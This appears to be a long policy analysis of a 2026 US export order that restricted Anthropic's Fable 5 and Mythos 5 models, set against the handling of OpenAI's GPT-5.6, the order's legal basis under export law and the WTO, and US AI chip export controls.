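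The preview began on June 26 with around 20 companies that the government had approved. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI sent names to the government, which gave feedback on them. OpenAI said its strongest version, GPT-5.6 Sol, had found the beginnings of exploits in the Firefox and Chrome browsers but had not produced a working one, so it placed the model below the "critical" level in its own safety policy. The company said it had spent 700,000 hours of chip time attacking its own safeguards and planned two more weeks of human testing.

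OpenAI went along with the request but said publicly that such a process should not become "the long-term default". It had expected to stagger the release, but not to have the government approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*.

CAISI then ran more tests while OpenAI's engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions. On July 7 a source told Axios that the administration had cleared the model, and OpenAI released it to the public on July 9. In Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, a White House official disputes the word "cleared", saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models.

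| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| **What the government did** | Imposed a licence requirement, with criminal penalties | Made a request |
| **When** | Three days after launch | Before launch |
| **Who had access at first** | Nobody, then over 100 US organisations (Mythos 5 only) | About 20 approved companies |
| **How the company responded** | Disputed the danger and did not agree to withdraw the model | Agreed, but objected to the process |
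| **How long it lasted** | 18 days | 13 days |

The two delays were similar in length, and government testers examined both companies' models before general access began. We would expect this from officials who were worried about a level of capability, whoever had built it. Within two days of the Anthropic order, an official told Axios that any later model beyond the Mythos level would have to go through the government before release. The official said this before the criticism had grown, so it is hard to dismiss the treatment of OpenAI as an attempt to make the first decision look fair.

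Other evidence does point that way. That same weekend, a US official told *The Information* that the administration was unlikely to impose similar restrictions on other AI companies, according to Reuters. If OpenAI was surprised by how strict the limits were, officials probably toughened their plans late, after people began asking why only Anthropic was affected.

The comparison also doesn't show what would have happened if OpenAI had launched first and then refused to withdraw its model. Holding back a product that nobody has yet is far less disruptive than removing one from hundreds of millions of people. We can't isolate the effect of the quarrel because no company on good terms with the White House has refused to withdraw a Mythos-level model already on sale after a new jailbreak was found. The GPT-5.6 case is good evidence that the concern about Mythos-level models was real, but only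 modest evidence about whether a friendlier company would have received a letter like Lutnick's.

### Haste and weak technical understanding

Officials may not have known what they were doing, though both explanations so far assume they did. If Jassy spoke to Bessent in the afternoon, the letter arrived less than 30 hours later, and the people in charge were not well prepared for a technical argument. Axios described the administration's AI team in June as taking shape "on the fly". Sacks had stepped back from daily work. Sriram Krishnan, another architect of the administration's AI policy, was about to leave, and so was Cairncross's head of policy. Bessent and Cairncross disagreed over who should lead the response.

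Lutnick had signed the letter, but according to *Anthropic Meets Trump Officials to Resolve AI Export Restrictions* (2026), he became more heavily involved only over the following weekend, when the president brought him in. The agencies also seem not to have done their usual joint review of a new control.

Several features of the order make more sense as mistakes than as either malice or careful security policy:

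- Lutnick barred Anthropic's foreign employees from the models, including people the company needed to fix the safeguards. A government trying to get the jailbreak closed quickly would not have wanted that, and one trying to punish Anthropic had simpler ways.
- He left out Mythos Preview, the model that had caused the alarm in April and whose partner list had cost Anthropic the government's trust.
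- He made no exception for allied agencies that were testing the models for dangers.
- He restricted users by nationality, which Anthropic had no way to check. Officials may not have realised that they were shutting the models down for Americans too.

The order also came ten days after Trump signed an executive order that avoided mandatory licensing, and while another part of the Commerce Department was promoting AI exports. These contradictions suggest that the order was not part of a plan.

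Haste explains the form of the order much better than the choice of target. But if the NSA had been asking for controls for weeks, someone had time to draft a narrower order. Anthropic was the target of this mistake in large part because it had just released the most capable model.

The quarrel may have made the order harsher and quicker without being the reason for it. Officials who like a company are more willing to give it another day, believe its engineers and accept that a flaw is minor. Anthropic had little goodwill left after the Pentagon dispute and the argument over the South Korean carrier.

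### Putting the evidence together

The table gives rough probabilities for the main facts. The second column assumes that officials would not have issued the order without the political quarrel, and the third assumes that they would have issued it anyway. The numbers are judgments, and others will reasonably choose different ones.

| Fact | If the quarrel was decisive | If it was not | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
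| GPT-5.5 stayed on sale | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Officials set a very short deadline and gave no evidence in the letter | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.33 |
| Officials had approved 111 Mythos partners | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| The NSA reportedly sought controls before the launch | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| The order ended after a fix, with no reported demand about the Pentagon | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.67 |
| The government also held back GPT-5.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.71 |

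The ratios multiply to about 0.38. Someone who starts at even odds should therefore put the probability that the quarrel was decisive at about 28%. That rises to about 53% for someone who accepts the August ruling and so starts at 3 to 1 in favour of a political motive.

The last two facts partly overlap, because officials may have settled with Anthropic and restrained OpenAI to calm the same critics. Without the GPT-5.6 row, the person who started at 3 to 1 ends at about 62%. Unless one starts out strongly distrusting the administration, it is more likely than not on this evidence that a security concern would have produced some restriction anyway. Members of Congress were similarly divided. Senator Angus King told CyberScoop (*Lawmakers leery about Trump administration's Anthropic order*, 2026) that he was "a little skeptical" because of the administration's known antipathy to Anthropic,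 while Representative Andrew Garbarino said that it was right to treat AI hacking as a national-security issue.

### Records that would settle it

Anthropic saw the Pentagon's internal risk assessment only after it sued, and that document strongly influenced the decision in the California case. Comparable records on the export order would probably reveal as much.

Congress has asked for some of them. In a letter described in Representative Liccardo's office's *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026), four House members requested the technical evaluations behind the order and the standard of evidence that Commerce had applied. In August five senators asked which officials make such decisions and how the administration would treat developers with similar capabilities consistently, in a letter published by Senator Gillibrand's office (2026). Most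 of the senators' questions are about current and future policy. A standard that officials write afterwards can't show why they acted on June 12, so the most useful records are those from before 5:21 that afternoon:

- **The NSA's recommendation.** If it predates Fable 5 and covers any model above a certain level of capability, the political explanation loses much of its force. If it names only Anthropic and gives no technical reason, that explanation becomes stronger.
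- **The NSA's review of Amazon's findings.** It would show whether anyone tried the same prompts on GPT-5.5, and what officials meant when they said they had "proof".
- **Drafts of the letter.** Their dates would show how long officials had been preparing it, and earlier versions might show whether somebody proposed a narrower order or one that included OpenAI.
- **Messages between Trump, Wiles, Bessent, Cairncross and Lutnick on June 11 and 12.** A remark about the lawsuits or the company's politics would matter much more than anything officials have since told reporters.
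- **The request to Amazon, if there was one.** Officials who asked for feedback on Fable 5 alone may have been looking for a problem with Anthropic. If they asked about every leading model, they were probably looking for a problem with AI.

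## Must the government prove its security claim in law?

The US government rarely has to prove to a judge that an export control is necessary. Under ECRA, officials have broad powers over exports and face little of the usual court review. They must still stay within the powers Congress gave them, and many lawyers doubt that Lutnick did so when he restricted access to a hosted model. One of Anthropic's customers sued on that ground, but the order ended before a judge could rule.

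### The powers Lutnick cited

Lutnick relied partly on section 4817 of the U.S. Code, which covers emerging technologies that are "essential to the national security". An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power. But BIS had already issued ordinary rules under the same section, including one in 2022 on software for designing advanced chips, so the expert probably meant that Commerce had never used it to restrict one company by letter.

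Section 4817 lets Commerce control technology that the government has identified through a set procedure. The Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State are supposed to jointly study public and classified information and let the public comment. Commerce can then impose controls, including interim ones, "such as by informing a person that a license is required". Soon after ECRA passed, the law firm Akin Gump concluded in *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* (2018) that the act effectively required a regular process involving several agencies.

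There is no public sign that the government ever identified Fable 5, Mythos 5 or models like them in this way. Officials could reply that an interim control is useless in an emergency if they must first wait for comments. They could also point out that BIS asked for comments on AI in 2018, though that request covered 14 broad fields, from biotechnology to robotics, and was meant to help BIS decide which technologies within them to control.

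Lutnick also cited section 744.22 of the EAR, which lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities give this fear a factual basis, but knows of no precedent for using the rule against all foreigners worldwide.

The best defence of the order's scope is the risk of diversion. A Chinese military-intelligence officer could open an account from Portugal, and a rule limited to China would not cover that account. This reasoning fits Fable 5, which anyone could sign up for. It is much weaker for Anthropic's own engineers, whom the company can identify, and for the vetted organisations that had access to Mythos 5.

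ECRA contains a power that fits the stated fear better. Section 4812 of the U.S. Code (2021) requires the President to control activities of Americans and American companies that relate to specific foreign military intelligence agencies, even when those activities are not exports. Commerce could have used this power to forbid Anthropic to serve those agencies, although it would not have covered service to an ordinary programmer in Canada.

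### Is an answer an export?

The powers Lutnick cited apply only to exports and similar transfers. Under ECRA, exporting means sending an item out of the United States "in any manner" or releasing technology or source code to a foreigner inside the country. Fable 5's users never receive the model. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, describes what crosses the border as "access to capability rather than possession of technology".

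BIS itself has provided the strongest argument against the order. In three advisory opinions, issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, it took the position that using software remotely is not an export if the customer receives no technology or source code. According to Mayer Brown, the opinions were still on the BIS website in June. The House also voted in January to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that members thought it did not have that power. (This second point is weaker, because legislators sometimes pass a bill just to remove doubt.)

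In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Loveless sets out the government's argument that export controls have always covered intangible technology, and that an advanced AI model is the kind of dual-use capability they exist to govern. The argument is right about intangible technology, since an engineer who explains over the phone how to make a controlled jet-engine part has exported technology. But the engineer's listener learns how to make the part, while someone who asks Fable 5 to check a program learns about the program and almost nothing about how to build Fable 5.

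BIS drew this distinction in a 2016 rule quoted by Harvard Law Review. The rule explained that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release, and that potential access is not a release because it does not reveal the underlying technology.

Commerce could answer that distillation changes this, because a developer who collects millions of a model's answers can use them to reproduce some of its abilities. The Harvard Law Review compares distillation to working backwards from object code, the form of a program that computers run, to something like its source code. A skilled person can do this, but BIS doesn't treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. If the possibility of slow, imperfect extraction doesn't make sharing object code an export, it is hard to see why it should make access to a hosted model one.

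The comparison helps Anthropic less with customers abroad, because sending them object code can be an export of software. Even so, distillation is a poor reason to ban everyone, since a student who asks one question has copied nothing useful. Distillation might justify a rule about accounts that send thousands of requests a day.

### Could each answer be controlled technology?

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) considers separately how well export law fits the weights of Anthropic's model, the model's answers, and access to it. Weights fit best, but they stay on Anthropic's servers, so a control on them would mostly affect the company's foreign staff. Access fits worst. The answers are more promising for the government, because the Export Control Reform Act defines technology to include information necessary for the development, production or use of an item.

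If a foreign user gets Fable 5 to explain how to build a hacking tool that BIS already controls, the user has received the explanation, so nobody needs to decide whether Anthropic released the model. The theory could rest on BIS's 2021 rule, which controls some of the know-how behind intrusion software. But a repair that Fable 5 makes to a customer's code might fall within that rule's exception for legitimate security work.

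The theory covers dangerous answers much better than it covers Lutnick's order. Most people ask the models for contract summaries, spreadsheet help and other things that have nothing to do with any controlled item. Lutnick imposed the licence requirement on the models themselves and did not name the items for which their answers would be necessary. Harvard Law Review adds that answers nobody has asked for yet are only potential access.

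Rozenshtein accepts that a ban on all access would need a preventive justification, that Anthropic's safeguards could not be trusted to stop the dangerous answers. The legal dispute therefore depends on the factual one about the jailbreak. Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible" before the letter became public. Harvard Law Review, which had the text of the letter, found its legal backing "novel and uncertain". Harvard Law Review's judgment is more persuasive for ordinary users, but the government has a much stronger case for employees who handle the weights.

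### The free-speech objection

Anthropic's customer argued in court that Fable 5 and its answers are "informational materials". Congress stopped presidents from using their emergency economic powers to block the import or export of such materials, which include books, films and news reports. Section 4813(b) of ECRA extends this limit to export controls, and section 4817 repeats it for emerging technologies, contrary to Harvard Law Review's claim that export controls lack it.

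The exemption may still not protect the customer. It excludes materials that the government controlled on national-security grounds under an older export law. A court would have to decide how that exclusion works now that ECRA has replaced the older law, and whether an answer written by a machine for one person resembles a book at all.

Export restrictions can also be challenged on constitutional grounds. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about the encryption controls, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court accepted that the government could still regulate code for good enough reasons. An AI model's answer is a harder case because judges have not settled whose speech it is. The Supreme Court has said that foreigners abroad have no First Amendment rights. Americans have a right to receive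 information, but Lutnick did not forbid Anthropic to answer them, and the government would argue that they lost access because of the company's technical limits.

Anthropic might have had a simpler defense. The EAR don't apply to software that its owner has published, which can include making it available to anyone who wants to subscribe. Fable 5's weights were never public, so the exception seems not to apply. But if the government insists that every user receives the model, then Anthropic had offered it to the whole public three days before the order, and the exception might apply after all.

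### What officials had to consider

When the agencies identify a technology, section 4817 also requires them to consider how far other countries have developed it, how well controls would limit its spread, and how controls would affect its development in the United States. These factors closely match the third, fourth and fifth premises of the security case. Section 4813 separately requires Commerce to have a process for assessing whether comparable foreign products would make a control ineffective.

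Before the dispute over Fable, Cremean (2025) applied the three considerations to AI in *AI Export Controls*. She concluded that many controls on AI software would be ineffective, and she thought this was why officials had imposed so few. She did not rule out future controls but wanted them to be narrow.

On June 18 the four House members asked Lutnick whether he had followed this procedure. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Liccardo, contains twelve questions. They asked what facts supported the military-intelligence finding, whether other models had the same capability, and whether officials had tested every model against the same standard. They also asked whether officials had given Anthropic the evidence and a chance to fix the problem. They requested a reply by June 26 and offered to hold a classified meeting if necessary.

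The fullest public answer came in July, when BIS's head, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, testified to the House Committee on Foreign Affairs. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler said there had been no interagency review and none was required, because is-informed letters don't need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments. He would not confirm that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model.

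Kessler's answer about procedure is only partly convincing. Section 744.22 does let BIS send a letter without a joint review, but Section 4817, which Lutnick had also cited, applies to technology that several agencies have identified together. The table compares Section 4817's requirements with what officials have disclosed.

| What section 4817 requires | What is publicly known about the June 12 order |
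|---|---|
| Several agencies identify the technology. | Kessler said there was no interagency review. |
| They consider its development abroad. | Officials have published no assessment. By Anthropic's account, a Chinese model found the same flaws. |
| They consider the effect on its development in the United States. | Officials have published no assessment. The order barred Anthropic's foreign engineers from its newest models. |
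| They consider whether controls would limit its spread. | Officials cited a risk of diversion but did not say how much the order would reduce it. |
| The public can comment. | The order took effect at once. |

When members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler said that was CAISI's job. CAISI's reported praise for the old safeguards therefore counts against the order. If CAISI gave Lutnick a different assessment before June 12, that assessment would greatly strengthen the government's case.

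Kessler also told the committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the officially voluntary process in Trump's June executive order. Representative Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the administration increasingly makes major policy through private letters instead of rules that apply equally to everyone.

### How far a court would check

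People who think a federal agency has acted unreasonably normally sue under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA). A judge can then examine the evidence the agency had and cancel a decision that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". In section 4821 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, Congress exempted most export-control decisions from this review and from the APA's rules on public comment. The separate comment period in section 4817 still applies because it is part of the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA).

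An earlier export statute contained a similar exemption. In 1991 the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency that recommends improvements to government procedure, concluded that the exemption was unnecessary and should be repealed. Congress kept the exemption when it passed ECRA.

A challenger can still claim that an official violated the Constitution or plainly exceeded the powers granted by the statute. The second kind of claim is hard to win, and in a 2025 case about nuclear waste, the Supreme Court compared it to a Hail Mary pass. In 2024, the Court ruled that judges should no longer defer to agencies' readings of unclear laws, but it based that ruling on the APA, so it is uncertain how much the ruling helps someone challenging an export control. Cremean's survey of the law before the June order found that courts generally uphold export decisions.

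The two rulings on the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic suggest that a lot can depend on how closely a court reviews the government's claim. The California judge, who studied internal documents, found retaliation, according to Kelley (2026), *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. The Washington appeals court accepted the Pentagon's security concerns, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*. Anthropic could have brought a similar retaliation claim against the export order, but without the APA it might have struggled to get the internal documents.

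### The lawsuit that ended without a ruling

Anthropic negotiated over the export order instead of suing, but Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes software for drafting and managing legal cases, sued the government in Washington on June 23. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion asked the judge to cancel the order and planned to seek an injunction that would have stopped the government from enforcing it.

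Legion was building Fable 5 into its products and employed developers in Canada. Because the letter was addressed to Anthropic, Legion had to show that the government had caused its loss. It argued that Anthropic "took no independent action" and had only obeyed a command under threat of penalties, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. A wilful violation can carry up to 20 years in prison, so Anthropic had good reason not to test the law by ignoring the letter.

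Legion argued that the order exceeded ECRA and other statutes and that no existing export classification covered access to a hosted model, according to the summary of the complaint in MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Section 744.22 weakens the second argument because it allows BIS to require a licence for an item that has no special classification if the danger lies in who will use it. The government would still have had to show that access was an export.

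The order ended a week after Legion sued, and Legion dropped the case once it had access again. In Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". Courts usually dismiss a case when the challenged order has ended, but they make exceptions if the government could easily repeat it or if such orders tend to end before anyone can get a ruling. Legion could have argued both, since Lutnick had reserved the right to bring the order back and it had lasted 18 days.

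Commerce therefore never had to defend its reading of the law, and a similar letter to another developer would raise the same questions.

### The World Trade Organization's exception

Under the GATT, countries have also agreed generally not to limit exports through bans or licensing systems. But the treaty's security exception lets a government take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain circumstances, including when the action relates to supplying armed forces or is taken during a "war or other emergency in international relations".

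The World Trade Organization (WTO), which settles disputes under the GATT, first ruled on the exception in 2019. Ukraine had complained that Russia was restricting Ukrainian goods on their way across Russian territory to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Russia replied that only it could judge its own security needs, and the United States supported that view. The WTO's panel of judges disagreed:

- Whether an emergency exists is a question of fact that a panel can decide. Armed conflict or a serious crisis qualifies, but political or economic differences are not enough on their own.
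- A government can largely define its own essential security interests, but it must do so in good faith. The less the situation resembles a war, the more clearly it has to explain them.
- The restriction must be at least a plausible way of protecting those interests.

Russia won anyway, because its conflict with Ukraine was clearly an emergency and the restrictions had a plausible connection to it. The test is much easier to meet than the six premises, because a government doesn't have to show that its measure works well, costs less than it saves or is milder than the alternatives. But a trade barrier that uses security as an excuse could fail the good-faith requirement.

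On December 9, 2022, WTO panels rejected the United States' security defence of its tariffs on steel and aluminium because they found no emergency of the kind WTO rules require. Three days later, China complained to the WTO about the American controls on advanced chips that had begun that October. It argued that the controls broke WTO rules on export restrictions and equal treatment, and accused the United States of stretching the idea of national security to protect its industry. The United States agreed to talks but maintained that the WTO could not review questions of national security. China did not ask for a panel during the next two years.

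Even a Chinese victory might have changed little, because the United States could have appealed, as it did with the steel rulings. The WTO's Appellate Body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because Washington blocks the appointment of new members, and a ruling appealed there is left without legal force.

Allies had even less chance of successfully challenging the June order at the WTO. The GATT covers goods, but a hosted model looks more like a service. The WTO's agreement on services mainly limits how a country treats foreign suppliers, so it probably gives Canada or Japan no claim when the United States withholds an American service from them.

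### What a ruling would and wouldn't settle

If a judge had cancelled the June order because a model's answer is not an export, the ruling would not have settled how dangerous Fable 5 was. Congress passed ECRA in 2018, before large numbers of people used advanced AI models over the internet, and may have left a gap in the law. Officials can face a real danger without having the legal power to deal with it in the way they choose.

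A lawful order can also fail to improve security. Commerce could probably forbid Anthropic to serve Chinese military intelligence, and a court would be unlikely to ask whether that agency's officers already had an equally good Chinese model. Because courts would review so little, a government win would mainly show that officials had the power they claimed.

The government's decision to skip the public procedure is only weak evidence of a hidden motive. BIS also used confidential letters to restrict Nvidia and AMD, so it did not invent a harsher method for Anthropic. The loss of information matters more, because section 4817 would have required officials to compare Fable 5 with foreign models and consider how a control would affect American developers. They could publish a summary of any such comparison they made before June 12 without revealing how to carry out a jailbreak.

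## Do the chip controls serve security or commercial advantage?

The controls on AI chips have been in place since October 2022, under two presidents, so they offer more evidence of what officials wanted and what a restriction achieved than an order that lasted 18 days. The basic ban fits a security aim, though a very broad one. Several exceptions officials have made since 2025 fit financial or trade-bargaining aims better.

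### "As large of a lead as possible"

On October 7, 2022, BIS began requiring licences to send China the most advanced chips and the equipment for making them. It warned that China could use them to develop weapons of mass destruction, speed up military planning and abuse human rights. A year later it tightened the rules, saying they were aimed at chips "critical for military advantage". Two more rules in December 2024 made it harder for China to produce such chips itself. Faegre Drinker (2024) reports much the same grounds for those two rules, citing advanced weapons and AI with military uses.

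Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had stated a wider aim in a speech three weeks before the first rules. The United States had once been content to stay a couple of generations ahead of its rivals in key technologies, but Sullivan said this was no longer enough and that the country must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips.

The military aim alone doesn't explain why the rules are so broad. An army can do a lot with a few chips, and Reuters found in January 2024 that Chinese military bodies and state research institutes were buying small batches of Nvidia chips despite the ban. BIS restricted sales to every company in China, including makers of shopping and video apps. That makes it harder for civilian buyers to pass chips to the army, but it mainly limits how much AI the whole country can build and run. The rules therefore fit Sullivan's aim of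 keeping a lead, which is a security aim only if the lead brings a military advantage that officials can name.

The controls were plainly not meant to help American chipmakers, since they cost those companies sales and Nvidia has opposed them throughout. American AI developers do gain when Chinese competitors can't get chips, and one of them, Anthropic, has argued publicly for stricter controls. But BIS issued the first rules almost eight weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when there was hardly a chatbot market to protect.

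Nvidia soon designed chips for China that stayed within the limits. The 2022 rules covered only chips that both calculated fast and exchanged data fast with other chips, so Nvidia slowed the data exchange and sold the results as the A800 and H800. BIS closed that gap in October 2023, and Nvidia responded with the slower H20.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 extended the controls from China to most of the world. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* likens its three tiers to first class, coach and no ticket. The United States and 18 partners could buy chips almost freely. Most other countries each got a quota equal to about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips through 2027, with ways for trusted companies to exceed it. China remained shut out. The quotas were meant to limit diversion and to keep the largest data centres in the United States and close allies, which is both a security aim and a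 commercial one. Nvidia and allies in the middle tier disliked the rule, and BIS never enforced it.

### Selling exceptions

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chips to China because they might end up in a supercomputer there. By July it had decided to allow the sales. Bessent called the H20 a "negotiating chip" in trade talks with China, and Lutnick linked the decision to a deal on rare-earth magnets, most of which China makes. In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from sales of such chips to China. Trump said he had first asked for 20%.

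Receiving magnets and money doesn't make an H20 less useful in a supercomputer, so the government appears to have used the restriction as leverage and then sold permission to export. Officials did have security arguments for allowing the sales. Fighter jets and missiles contain rare-earth magnets, so recovering the supply helps American defence. Lutnick also said that selling China weaker chips would get its developers "addicted" to American technology. Neither argument justifies the 15% payment. Congress forbids officials to charge a fee for an export licence, and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The government never turned the arrangement into a regulation, and Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025, partly because Beijing discouraged companies from buying them.

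In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the much stronger H200 if the government received 25%. In January BIS replaced its presumption of denial for such chips with case-by-case review. According to Baker McKenzie, an exporter must certify that enough chips remain for American buyers, have a third party in the United States test the chips, and check its customers and their arrangements for remote access. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) explains that the chips passed through the United States so that the government could collect a 25% tariff. A tariff on imports also avoids the ban on taxing exports.

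On BIS's scale of computing speed, the H200 scores nearly seven times as high as the H20 and more than three times the level at which a chip counts as most advanced. Officials who thought the H20 too dangerous in April could not approve the H200 in December by the same standard. They could approve it by a standard that rises as American chips improve, since Nvidia was by then selling Americans chips more than twice as fast as the H200, and China would stay a generation behind. This is close to the older policy that Sullivan had rejected. It is a coherent security policy, and it accounts for the customer checks but not for the 25% payment to the government.

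Nvidia has halted shipments of licensed chips to China for now, after selling $2.4 billion worth there in one quarter, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reports that the company also left Chinese data centres out of its next forecast.

| Measure | Position in early December 2026 |
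|---|---|
| Rules of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024 | In force, with amendments |
| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Never enforced, and removed on November 19, 2026 |
| H20 sales for 15% of revenue, August 2025 | Few sales followed, and the stronger H200 overtook the deal |
| H200 sales for a 25% tariff, January 2026 | Nvidia announced on November 17 that it had stopped shipping |
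| Rule on remote access, November 2026 | In force since November 19, and open to public comment until January 19, 2027 |

### The rule of November 2026

The November rule covers advanced chips that Chinese companies rent abroad instead of buying. The Bureau of Industry and Security requires a licence to supply such chips to a foreign data centre if the supplier knows the centre will provide a "significant volume" of computing to companies from Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP).

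BIS calculates a chip's TPP by multiplying the trillions of operations the chip can perform per second by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 can perform about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is roughly 15,800. It is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, but each number is half as long, so the TPP stays the same. The aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPPs of all the chips involved.

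The limit therefore equals about 760 H200s, or about 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s, which score around 36,000 each. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model in a little under two months on 2,048 H800s, which have the same score as the H200. With 760 of these chips, the training would have taken about five months. The same 760 chips would take more than ten years at typical efficiency to reach 10²⁶ operations, the threshold at which BIS once controlled model weights.

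Without a licence, a Chinese company can thus still rent enough computing power to train a useful model, but not one of the largest. Morrison Foerster explains that the limit applies to one data centre or to several that are linked and work as a unit. A company might try to rent just under the limit from each of several unconnected operators. That would be awkward for training, because the chips must constantly exchange results, but it would work well for running many copies of a finished model.

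The control also applies if a data centre takes on Chinese customers after it receives the chips. Operators that already served such customers above the limit have until February 17, 2027 to obtain a licence. BIS will judge applications case by case. It has exempted commercial recommender systems, which choose what a shopper or a social media user sees next, but the exemption will be hard to enforce because the same chips can also train language models.

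The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. Chips for companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports.

Politics clearly influenced the rule's timing. BIS issued it on November 16, four days after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials suspect of diverting chips to China. BIS skipped the usual public comment period (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). It also, unusually, announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," an analyst told Stan (2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips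 in overseas data centres*). But the scandal doesn't explain the rule's content, because ten months earlier the House had voted by a large majority for powers over remote access.

### Why are American companies excluded?

BIS has a plausible security reason for treating American companies more leniently in the five countries, because it can demand their records and prosecutors can reach their executives. A cloud company based in Singapore may have hidden Chinese owners or move its chips where American investigators can't follow. Officials have Megaspeed in mind. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, writes that the company bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and built data centres across Southeast Asia.

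The exclusion is also narrow, because it lifts the licence requirement for the five countries but not the one for data centres with Chinese customers. Microsoft can ship chips to its own site in Malaysia without a licence, but it would need one if it planned to rent more than 12,000,000 units of them to Alibaba. If officials had wanted to hand the Chinese rental business to American companies, they would have exempted those companies from both requirements.

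Still, BIS's test is where a company has its headquarters, which is a poor measure of how well it guards its chips. A Japanese operator in Malaysia has to apply for a licence even if it is more careful than an American newcomer that doesn't need one. The earlier AI Diffusion Rule gave companies from 18 partners a similar route, but made them meet security standards and place no more than 7% of their computing in any one middle-tier country. American companies had to keep at least half of theirs at home. In 2026 BIS dropped the caps and excluded companies from the partner countries. In its analysis of the earlier rule, CSIS warned that every new foreign site adds another opportunity for diversion, even when an American company runs it, and that cloud companies go where power is cheap and incentives are generous.

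The controls predictably give American cloud companies a commercial advantage. Amazon, Microsoft and Google can expand in Singapore while their local competitors wait for licences, which Garekar calls a two-tier environment. The data-centre control also appears not to cover a Chinese company that rents computing power in Virginia, because selling a chip inside the United States is not an export.

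Diversion risk explains well why BIS trusts Microsoft more than Megaspeed, but not why it trusts an unknown American company more than an established Japanese one. Commercial preference explains that better, though officials writing a rule in a hurry may have picked a test that was easy to apply. BIS's next decisions should help show whether it was motivated by security or commercial preference. Singapore says it is discussing "trusted access" for its companies. If BIS licenses well-guarded foreign operators quickly or extends the exclusion to allies, it was probably worried about diversion. If such operators wait for months with no stated security objection, the controls are protecting American companies from foreign competition.

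### How much computing power has China gone without?

Besides renting AI chips, Chinese companies have obtained them mainly by buying the weaker models that Nvidia designed for China, smuggling better ones, and buying from Chinese makers such as Huawei. Estimates for each can be roughly compared using total processing performance (TPP).

| Source | Estimated number of chips | Score per chip | Total |
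|---|---|---|---|
| Legal H20 sales, 2024 | About 1,000,000 | 2,368 | 2.4 billion |
| Smuggled chips, 2024 | 140,000 | Up to 15,800 | Up to 2.2 billion |
| Huawei's production, 2025 | Up to 200,000 | About 12,000 | Up to 2.4 billion |

The H20 estimate comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis. The figure for smuggling is the middle estimate in CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), which gives a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The table's total is calculated as if every smuggled chip were as good as an H100, which is generous. BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, gave Congress the ceiling for Huawei in June 2025, and Huawei may have made more since. The H20's fast memory also makes it better at running models than its TPP score suggests.

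Even so, the comparison shows how much one exception can matter. Reuters reported in December 2025 that an H200 cost about $27,000. At that price, $2.4 billion buys nearly 90,000 H200s with a combined score of 1.4 billion. If the licensed chips were all H200s, Nvidia legally supplied China in three months with more than half the computing power that a year of H20 sales had provided.

These purchases are also good evidence that the controls had been keeping chips from companies that wanted them, since buyers wouldn't pay smugglers a premium for chips they could easily get elsewhere. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money.

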